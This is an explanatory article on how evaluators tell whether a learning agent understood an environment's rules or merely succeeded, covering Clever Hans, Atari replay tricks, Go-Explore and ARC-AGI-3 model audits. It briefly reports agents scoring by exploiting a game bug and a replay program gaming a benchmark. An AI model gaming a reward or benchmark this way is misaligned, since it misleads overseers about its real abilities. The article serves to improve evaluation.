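# How to tell whether a learning agent has learned an environment's rules or only succeeded at its task

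## Why a success does not show what was learned

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and changes how it chooses them as it gains experience. It may be a program that plays a video game, a robot in a warehouse or an animal in a laboratory, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Evaluators usually judge an agent by its task success, meaning whether it reaches the goal they score. An agent can succeed because it has worked out how its environment behaves, but it can also succeed by following a cue that happens to work or by repeating a sequence of actions that once led to a win. The scores may be identical, so evaluators need further tests to find out what the agent learned.

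### States, policies and rules

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. The transition function gives the state that follows each action in each state, or the probabilities of several states if chance plays a part. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, write it as T: S × A → Δ(S), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Δ(S) the set of probability distributions over states. An observation is what the agent sees, which is often only part of the state. A policy maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A reward is a number the designer assigns to an outcome, such as 1 for reaching an exit and 0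 for anything else.

A policy determines what an agent does, while a transition function also covers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent can follow an excellent policy without representing those alternative outcomes. An agent that represents how states change under actions has a world model, which may be explicit, as in a chess program that simulates moves, or implicit in the workings of a neural network.

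A rule, or mechanism, is a regularity in the environment by which an action has a particular effect under a particular condition. Rule understanding means having information about the rules that helps an agent act, predict and adapt correctly when its past successes alone do not determine what to do. This definition is operational, so an agent need not be conscious of a rule or able to put it into words. It may also understand one rule of an environment while missing another.

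### The lever corridor

A small invented environment shows how little a perfect score can reveal. The lever corridor is a row of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 4. The exit is in cell 7, behind a closed door, and a lever in cell 1 opens the door. The agent has three actions: left, right and pull. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether the door is open, so the transition function contains entries such as these:

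- in cell 1 with the door closed, pull opens the door;
- in cell 3 with the door closed, pull changes nothing;
- in cell 6 with the door closed, right leaves the agent in cell 6;
- in cell 6 with the door open, right takes the agent to the exit.

The shortest win takes ten actions: three left, one pull and six right. The lever is red in every training episode, or practice run. The colour has no effect on the door, but nothing in training shows this.

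Suppose that three agents come out of training.

- The replayer performs the ten winning actions in order, whatever it sees.
- The cue follower walks to the red object, pulls, and then walks right.
- The rule learner knows that pulling the lever opens the door and that the door blocks the exit, and it works out the route from there.

All three agents score 100% in ten actions. You could not tell them apart even from a complete recording of their training episodes, because they make the same movements. This is a general weakness of benchmarks that score agents by reward. Warrier and colleagues write that high performance on such benchmarks "may arise from memorized policies".

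### How much a test result proves

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made the evidence more probable. For a test of rule understanding, the measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the agent knows the rules, divided by its probability if the agent does not. Bayes' rule then says how far the result should move an observer's opinion:

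posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If an observer starts with even odds that an agent from the corridor knows the rules, the odds should stay even after the agent wins another ordinary episode. Agents that know the rules always win such episodes, but so do replayers and cue followers, so each win has a likelihood ratio of 1 and even a thousand more would not change the odds.

Now suppose the observer finds a test that 95% of rule learners pass and only 10% of other agents pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so it moves the odds that the agent has learned the rules from even to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1 to 18, and lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. Because the starting odds also matter, an observer who began at 1 to 9 would be only slightly above even odds after a pass.

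The 10% figure also depends on the choice of other agents. If the agent starts in cell 5, the replayer fails, because three steps left bring it to cell 2, where pulling does nothing. The cue follower still wins, so passing this test is strong evidence against replay but no evidence against reliance on colour.

### A horse that followed a cue

The best-known cue follower was Clever Hans, a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught it to read, count and calculate. The horse answered by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 experts found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. They were right, but von Osten's honesty did not show that the horse could add.

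In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. He held up cards with numerals, and the horse Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 tests when no one could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when Pfungst repeated them and the experimenters knew the total.

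The first kind of trial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since a horse that reads and a horse that watches the questioner would both do well. If a reading horse misses about 2% of the hidden cards and a watching horse about 92%, each miss is 46 times as probable from the watching horse, and Hans missed about 45 cards. The 2% may be too low, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If a reading horse got only 80% right, each miss would still count more than four to one against reading, and the 45 misses would far outweigh the four or so hits.

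Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made, without knowing it, when the taps reached the right number.

In an earlier round of 108 tests, Pfungst used smaller blinders. He could not tell whether Hans had seen past them in 39 tests, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as tests without sight. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without sight and seemed not to need visual signs. If a control does not reliably block the cue, an agent that only follows the cue can pass. The likelihood ratio then moves back towards 1, so a pass is weaker evidence that the agent learned the rules.

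### Skill that experience can buy

People are used to judging ability by performance, and this mostly works with other people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. The inference does not hold for a machine, because its designers can supply the skill by other means. A program without the general ability may still be almost certain to play well.

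Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he argues that unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data can produce any level of skill. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with suitable actions and, in a new situation, returns the action stored for the most similar one. Given enough samples, such a table can "solve" any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, even though no part of the table represents what an action does.

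Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played a restricted version of the game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

However, Chollet's distinction is not quite the same as the one between understanding the rules and succeeding at the task. An agent might need an enormous amount of practice to discover what the lever does, but still know it afterwards. A huge training set makes a high score weaker evidence that the agent understands the rules, because other explanations for the score become more plausible, but it does not show that the agent hasn't learned them.

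### Reading the manner of a success

If an agent's score doesn't show what it learned, the way it reached that score might be more informative. Psychologists tried to use this kind of evidence early on, and their disputes show how hard it is to interpret.

For *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Thorndike shut hungry cats, dogs and chicks in boxes that opened when the animal performed some simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord or pressing a lever, and timed every escape. One cat, number 12, took 160 seconds to get out of the first box, then 30, 90 and 60; by the last few of its 24 trials it needed 6 or 7. Thorndike thought the cat scrambled about until it hit the loop by accident, and that the resulting pleasure "stamped in" the successful movement while the useless ones died away. He argued that an animal that saw how the box worked should do the right thing at once from then on, so its escape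 times should drop suddenly. In scores of cases he found no sudden drop that required reasoning to explain it. Two cats that had escaped several times from a box with a thumb-latch later failed to get out of it.

The slope of the curve is weaker evidence than Thorndike took it to be. He conceded that the curve can drop abruptly without any inference if the act is very easy. It can also decline gradually because an animal that already knows what to do is becoming more dexterous. Later research averaged many animals into one curve, and the review *Slow or sudden* (2022) points out that this hides how rapidly many individuals pass from novice to expert. Thorndike plotted individual cats, so this objection applies more to his successors.

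Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, reported the sudden solutions that Thorndike had missed. In one experiment on Tenerife, he hung a basket of fruit out of reach and set it swinging so that it came near a scaffolding. A chimpanzee named Chica looked the scene over, ran to the scaffolding and waited there with outstretched arms. Köhler insisted that the observer exclude chance results, which he thought were recognizable because they consist of disconnected movements, while a genuine solution runs through without a break. His criterion of insight was "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field".

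Experiments with pigeons later made that form seem weaker evidence of insight. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) examined the features that had impressed Köhler's readers: the pause, the sudden onset and the smooth execution. As Cook and Fowler (2014) recount, each of three pigeons faced a banana out of reach and a box some distance away. In less than two minutes, each pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Epstein attributed the performance to a combination of separately trained behaviours. The debate remains unresolved, and *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) describes sceptics who still attribute such feats to associative learning, the linking of acts and situations through experience.

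When Köhler changed the place that the swinging basket approached, the chimpanzees climbed to the new correct spot. An animal repeating its last success would have returned to the old one, so this was better evidence than the smoothness of their behavior.

### Failing in spite of the rules

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failure that the agent does not know the rules. Köhler accused Thorndike of this because many of his puzzle boxes hid most of their mechanism. A cat saw only the end of a cord or lever, so an animal able to understand a visible mechanism could not have used that ability. Thorndike had also recorded a hint that his cats treated mechanisms differently from arbitrary tricks. He trained some of them to get out by licking themselves. Over time the lick shrank to a gesture, and if it did not open the door, the cat did not immediately try again, as it would have with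 a thumb-piece. Thorndike could not explain the difference, and Köhler regretted that Thorndike had not pursued it.

An agent can also know the rules but use them badly. A rule learner in the corridor that plans only five moves ahead has no reason to walk to the lever, because the exit is ten moves away and no plan it considers ends in a reward. Another might plan perfectly but carry out each action correctly only 95% of the time. It would complete the ten-action run without an error in about 60% of episodes (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Some recent benchmarks distinguish these abilities in their design, including the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists modelling separately from planning and execution.

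A failed test is weaker evidence that an agent has not learned the rules when poor planning could also explain the failure. If 95% of rule learners and 10% of other agents pass, an agent with a 50% chance of knowing the rules before the test has about a 5% chance after failing it. If poor planning lowers the rule learners' pass rate to 50%, the chance after a failure is 36%.

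## Ruling out luck, brute search and memorised action sequences

An agent that acts at random can win the lever corridor. With three actions available at each step, a random ten-action episode matches the winning sequence with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − 1/59,049)^100,000, or about 82%.

The corridor is also deterministic, meaning the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. Once a program has found the winning sequence, it can record the ten actions and repeat them for a perfect score. This is one way to produce a replayer, and it requires no information about what the lever does.

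### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games, was once open to the same trick. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain that the console had no source of randomness, so each game always began in the same state and the player's actions determined everything that followed.

The Brute is an algorithm built to exploit the fact that the games never vary. It keeps a tree of the histories of actions and screens it has met, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. The same history and action always lead to the same result, so it needs to try an action only once after a given history to learn what follows.

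The Brute records the effects of actions, so in a narrow sense it has a model, but each entry belongs to one exact history. In the corridor, it might have an entry showing that left, left, left, pull opens the door but none for left, left, left, left, pull, even though the extra left leaves the agent in the same cell.

This was enough to compete with real learning methods. Machado and colleagues report that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in the evaluation by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2015), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. In their own five-game comparison with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, the Brute scored roughly twice as high on Asterix and Space Invaders but did much worse on the other three games.

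### Sticky actions and random starts

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every step, the environment executes the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. They reran the whole experiment with this noise, so the Brute had to search under it too.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
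|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN lost at most about 11%, and a third method, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen, lost less than 20%.

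An older control, random no-ops, varies the start instead. The evaluator makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, often up to 30, before it may play. Most Atari games run on a timer, so the wait changes where hazards and enemies are and a single fixed sequence stops working, though the wait has no effect in Freeway. Machado and colleagues also point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, and methods like the Brute still do well.

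Another option is to replace some actions with random ones. This can be unfair to a competent agent because one wrong move in Q\*bert can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a dangerous move by choosing another action before the character reaches the edge.

An agent that reads the screen can also score lower under noise, so a lower score does not prove that an agent was replaying a sequence. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of learned agents too, although Rainbow still outscored its predecessor, DQN. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Breakout policy that read the screen but had adapted to noise-free play and broke down under sticky actions. Three agents trained with the noise scored only 50 to 63, compared with 200 or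 more for expert play. It therefore helps to compare a failing agent with one trained with the noise.

### The replayer under both controls

The corridor example shows how much these controls reveal and how easily an evaluator can spoil them. Suppose the agent stays where it is when it tries to move left in cell 1, and the door stays open if the agent pulls the lever again.

Repeating the previous action matters only when the next action is different, which happens twice in the replayer's sequence, from left to pull and from pull to right. If the pull fails, the door stays shut. If the first step right fails, the replayer finishes one cell short of the exit. Its chance of winning is therefore 0.75², or 56%. If starts are instead drawn evenly from cells 2 to 6, the replayer wins from cells 2, 3 and 4, where three steps left always bring it to the lever, and loses from cells 5 and 6, so it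 wins 60% of the time.

If the episode still ends after ten steps, the rule learner does no better. It would notice that the pull had failed and pull again, but then run out of time. Even without noise, it would need 11 actions from cell 5 and 12 from cell 6. Unless the evaluator loosens the step limit, the test penalises the rule learner for the noise.

| Condition | Replayer | Rule learner, 10 steps | Rule learner, 15 steps |
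|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sticky actions | 56% | 56% | over 99% |
| Random starts | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Both | 34% | 47% | over 99% |

Under sticky actions with a ten-step limit, the rule learner and the replayer are equally likely to win, so a win doesn't help tell them apart. With a 15-step limit, a single win has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 in favour of the rule learner, because the replayer wins more than half the time. Ten wins in a row at that limit are much stronger evidence. The rule learner manages this about 99% of the time and the replayer about 0.3% of the time, a ratio of roughly 300.

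Random starts alone are a weaker test, because an agent could memorise five sequences, one for each starting cell, and choose the right one by looking once at the beginning. It would win from every start, but sticky actions would bring its win rate back down to 56%.

A looser step limit also helps an agent that acts at random. With 15 steps from cell 4 and no noise, its chance of winning rises from 1 in 59,049 to about 1 in 670, because it can waste a few moves and still win. The evaluator should therefore measure the random baseline under the same step limit as the real test.

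### Finding a win and making it robust

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) introduced Go-Explore, which searches for a winning sequence of actions and then, in a separate phase, uses training to make the result withstand noise. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards.

In the first phase, Go-Explore builds an archive of the situations it has reached. It treats two screens as the same situation if they match when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it exactly, and takes random actions from there. If it reaches a new situation, or finds a better route to one already in the archive, it stores the route. This phase used no neural network, yet it solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the best-scoring route exploited a bug that let the player stay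 in a treasure room and keep collecting gems. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out such routes before the second phase.

The first phase produces an agent that replays recorded actions. The second phase trains a network to do at least as well as those recordings in a game with noise. The network starts near the end of a recorded route, learns to finish from there, and then starts from earlier and earlier points until it can play from the beginning. Training with a single recorded route worked in 40% of attempts, but all five attempts with ten routes succeeded. The final networks solved the first level in 99.8% of tests with both sticky actions and random no-ops.

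Those tests rule out replay as the explanation for the networks' scores, which a test of the first phase could not have done. They don't show whether the networks learned the game's rules or only how to react well in situations near the recorded routes.

### Baselines, seeds and repeated attempts

A baseline shows what chance alone can achieve, so the designers of ARC-AGI-3 screen their games against random agents. However, a low baseline score doesn't rule out success by search. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, the standard learning algorithm PPO never found a reward on a robot task in runs of a billion frames, but Go-Explore solved it with an exploration phase of 20 million frames. An evaluator who had seen only PPO's failure might have concluded that the task required understanding.

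Training results also depend partly on chance. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another algorithm 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The distribution of results was often lopsided or had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their results fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Reporting the standard error instead makes such failures even harder to see, since it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend highlighting the individual learning curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

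Tests of rule understanding should also look at each seed separately because the same training program might produce an agent that replays a memorised action sequence with one seed and an agent that has learned the rules with another. Their average score would not describe either agent.

Retries need separate reporting too. Evaluators of language-model agents distinguish pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, the estimates are

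pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages each estimate over the tasks.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single passes through the benchmark, and scores still varied when the model's sampling was nominally deterministic.

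*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) summarises pass@k as the question "Can retries rescue the task?" Retries do rescue the replayer, which wins at least one of five sticky episodes 98% of the time, so a best-of-five score makes it look almost as good as the rule learner. But the replayer wins all five only 6% of the time, while the rule learner does so about 99% of the time. Reporting only the best of many attempts can therefore hide the evidence that the noise was meant to provide.

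Reporting a network's score from its best point in training causes a similar bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with this by retesting the best saved version of each network and reporting the new score.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistent results from consistent actions, which is also useful here. The agent that replays memorised actions gets results that vary with the noise, while the agent that has learned the rules adjusts its actions, so its results hardly vary.

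### Sudden jumps in the learning curve

Some psychologists have taken a sudden improvement as a sign that a learner has discovered a rule. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* recounts how abrupt steps in individual learning curves led researchers to doubt models of gradual association and propose that people try simple rules until one works. Averaging over a group hides these steps, as it did for Thorndike's successors. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes this problem in studies of people learning rules, and *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* describes it in mice learning a maze.

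Individual learning curves are worth plotting, but a sudden jump in one is weak evidence of insight. A program that searches the corridor at random and then replays its first win produces the most sudden jump possible, from almost nothing for tens of thousands of episodes to 100% from then on. The average over many such programs would rise smoothly, and half of them would have won by about episode 41,000.

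Gradual learning can also produce a jump. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023), 99 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, without announcement, the colour of the dots began to predict the right answer. About half the participants improved more abruptly than anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful.

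Löwe and colleagues gave an equivalent task to 99 very simple networks, which learned only by small adjustments and had no special mechanism for insight. Some but not all of them also switched suddenly after a delay. Each input had a gate, a number that multiplied its influence, and training pushed unhelpful gates towards zero. A network could slowly build up information about colour while the gate suppressed its effect, then change its behaviour quickly once the gate opened.

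The networks had picked up a real regularity, so a jump can still help show when something changed. An evaluator could save copies of an agent from just before and just after the jump and test both on the noisy episodes. If the later copy wins only 56% of them, the jump probably came from finding an action sequence.

### Agents that noise does not expose

Noise exposes an agent that ignores what it sees, but it may not expose one that has memorised what to do in each situation. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in mazes. Agents trained on only ten mazes earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on those mazes but scored below zero on new ones. Scores on the training mazes stayed high when Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions, random starts or both.

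The agents could even memorise mazes that had no pattern to learn. In one version, a coin flip decided whether each object was good or bad. After training on 1,000 of these mazes, agents still scored about 2.0 in the training mazes but slightly below zero in new ones. After a small disturbance, an agent was still in or near a situation it had already met, so it could carry on.

The cue follower in the corridor is just as safe. If it keeps pulling at the red object until the door opens, it recovers from a failed pull exactly as the rule learner does, and it can find the red object from any starting cell. With 15 steps, both agents win over 99% of episodes under every condition in the table, so the likelihood ratio between them is still 1. More episodes would not help because, as Milletarì and Kundu say of benchmarks in general, extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.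 Every episode here has a red lever, and the two agents would behave differently only if the evaluator changed its colour or put something else red in the corridor.

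## Auditing how an agent played: efficiency, later levels and reasoning records

Like the cue follower, an agent that wins with a false idea of the rules may do just as well under noise and random starts. An evaluator can learn more from how such agents play, including how many actions an agent needed when it first met the environment, how it coped when later levels used the same rules differently, and what it wrote while playing. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, provides all of this evidence. AI systems went from failing the benchmark to completing it within 2026.

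### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

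Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels add mechanisms or combine earlier ones in new ways. The designers avoided games that only made a single mechanism larger or harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it.

The designers also mapped the states that a player could reach in a level and estimated how often random play would win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they accepted a level only if a random player would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they let random agents occasionally win tutorials. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of the game ls20. If an agent that knows the rules always wins, a win on that level is 355 times as likely from that agent as from a random player, and a win on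 a level at the 1 in 10,000 threshold is 10,000 times as likely. These likelihood ratios do not apply to an agent with a mistaken theory of the game, because that agent does not act at random.

### Counting actions

The benchmark scores an agent by how many actions it takes compared with people who were also new to the game. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human count and a is the agent's. The human count is the median among the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. If the human count is 20 and the agent takes 40 actions, the score is (20/40)² = 0.25. An agent that takes 100 actions scores 0.04, and one that never finishes scores 0. Thinking and internal tool calls don't count as actions. ARC Prize stops a run once the agent has used five times the human count on a level, which costs the agent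 little because its score would be so low anyway.

The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from getting a huge score by finding an exploit that finishes a level in two moves. The technical report's formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and the score cannot exceed the total weight of the completed levels. An agent that finishes only the first level, the tutorial, therefore gets at most 6.7%, however efficiently it plays.

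With no step limit, an agent that acts at random in the lever corridor always wins eventually, after 117 actions on average. Suppose people seeing the corridor for the first time need 20 actions, 10 of them to find out what the lever does. If the evaluator records only whether the agent won, the random agent does as well as the people. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, a win in 117 actions would score about 0.03, but the cut-off at 100 actions would end such a run before the win.

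The action count is informative only when the agent is new to the environment. After training, the replayer wins the corridor in ten actions and would earn full marks. ARC Prize showed the same weakness in its own benchmark when it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human play. Partly for this reason, the official scores come from games that developers have not seen.

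An agent can still win some levels by searching. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% using a network that predicted which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a graph of the screens it had visited. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as searches that tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

An agent may also need few actions because it already knows a similar game. It may still understand the rules, but its action count would no longer measure how well it learns from new evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a possible sign of such prior knowledge on an earlier benchmark in the series, where Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

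### A level won on a false theory

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. To examine how the two models had played, the analysts collected 160 replays with their reasoning traces, the text a model produces while deciding what to do. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the traces with these strategies, and checked the findings by hand.

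The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus found by step 4 that one action rotated a container and saw by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to turn the container into position and then paint the target pattern.

ARC Prize also found that the models mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout and wasted actions testing ideas from that game.

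The remaining failure was winning a level without learning how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The player can switch to a second character, so Opus may have mistaken a switch for a teleport, although ARC Prize does not trace the error to this cause. The first level was forgiving enough for a plan based on the mistaken belief to work.

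The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus carried over its mistaken idea of what clicking did, and turned it into a rule that it should click each target to fill it. Opus never recovered and scored 2.04% for the game. An evaluator who saw only the first level would have recorded a fairly quick win.

The same thing could happen in the lever corridor. An agent might wander to cell 1, pull there, see the door open and conclude that pulling opens the door from anywhere. It would then walk out and win. If the next level started it in cell 4 again, it would pull there and the door would stay shut.

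Later levels can provide stronger evidence than the first if they are more likely to expose a false rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents with the correct rule win each level 90% of the time, while agents with a false rule win the first level 45% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A win on the first level then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the correct rule, and a win on the second has a ratio of 18.

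Failure on a later level is harder to interpret, as Opus's run on ar25 shows. Opus understood by step 4 that movement in this game was mirrored, and it won the first level with the correct idea. The second level added an axis that the player could move. Opus discovered this at step 227, but then began to follow rules it had invented about punching holes and needing a flip. It scored 0.15% for the game.

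The traces suggest that Opus understood the main mechanism of ar25 better than that of ka59. It won a level of ka59 with a false rule and failed a level of ar25 after finding the right one. But its score for ka59 was more than ten times as high, so the scores alone would suggest that it understood ka59 better.

The two models' traces also differed. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but had trouble committing to any of them. On ka59 it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but did not turn this into a plan, and on ar25 it named the mirror effect and then went back to wondering whether the game was Tetris, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. This comparison needs some caution because GPT-5.5's traces do not come from the runs behind its official score. It did not return its reasoning in the ordinary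 test, and ARC Prize ran it separately in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to explain itself more.

### What the model was allowed to remember

A language model plays a game through software called a harness, which shows the model each screen, sends its actions to the game and determines what information it has from earlier turns. ARC Prize used a minimal harness, without special tools, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

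In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that this harness caused much of its models' confusion. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that led to it. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

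OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between actions and swapped the deletions for compaction, in which a summary replaces a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text it generates. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

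OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet also accepted the use of general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered such settings fair but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

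This also casts some doubt on the May audit. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well keep reconsidering what game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's experiment used a later model, and the audit ran GPT-5.5 in a different mode, so the harness may not fully explain this behavior. But the audit could not distinguish a model that failed to form a theory from one that formed a theory and then lost it.

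ARC Prize then began reporting results for two harnesses. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

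Those were the best scores for each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap remains when the setting is the same. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At "none", the lowest setting, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did better with the adapter at "none" than with the standard harness at the maximum.

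By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100.00% for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported on the foundation's announcement of 4 December, which gave results for both harnesses:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum setting | semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not specified | 49.8% | 97.5% |
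| GPT-6.2 Astra | not specified | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's second score comes from OpenAI's own harness, and the other scores in that column come from the provider adapter.

Each row shows the same model in both columns, so a low score with the standard harness is weak evidence that the model cannot work out the rules. It may have found a rule and failed to write it down. A high score with the adapter is better evidence of what the model can do, because the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and adds no information about the games.

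Some harnesses contribute to the result. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search its history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with and without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program. When a harness supplies a method for discovering rules, the result shows what the model and harness can do together, and the model might not have used that method on its own.

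The change in efficiency was as large as the change in scores. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Blind search could hardly achieve this across dozens of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize also found that Astra's notes contained compact descriptions of objects, controls and planned moves. Together, the efficiency and the notes are strong evidence that Astra had usually learned enough of the rules to plan with them. A score for the whole game cannot show whether Astra understood each mechanism correctly.

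### False beliefs in winning runs

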